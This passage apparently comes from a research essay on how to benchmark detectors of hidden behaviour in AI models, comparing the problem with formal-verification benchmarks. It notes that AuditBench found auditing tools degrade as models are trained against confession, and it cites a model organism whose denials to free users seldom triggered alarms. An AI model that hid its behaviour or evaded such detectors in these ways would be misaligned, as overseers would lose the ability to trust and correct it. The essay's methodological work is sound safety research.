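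Detectors of hidden behaviour don't slow down in this way, so testers have to increase something else, such as the amount of training against confession. AuditBench did this in two steps and found that the tools got much worse. Finer steps would show whether accuracy falls gradually or collapses at some point. Either way, testers have to think of the right family of test cases, since solvers for parity games handled every published hard family until somebody designed Two Counters.

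Fresh instances, made after the developers have frozen their tool, show whether its results depend on the developers having seen the old ones. They no longer work for this test once they are public. Testers could keep them secret, but then outsiders couldn't find mistakes in them, and even the carefully built NeuroCodeBench had ten faulty instances. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set after one use and make a new one, which takes a lot of work but lets developers learn from the published sets.

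Publishing the timeouts takes almost no effort. Users need to know both that the 2026 version of ESBMC made no mistakes on NeuroCodeBench 2.0 and that it gave no answer on 798 of the 912 instances. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing its specifications for the programs it could not prove safe, which lets other groups try them and find out what the difficult ones have in common.

Most detectors of hidden behaviour have no timeouts to publish, but their developers could add an "unknown" answer for models or conversations that differ too much from the detector's training data. Testers would then have to check that the detector gives this answer in the right cases, such as the model organism whose denials to free users almost never raised an alarm.
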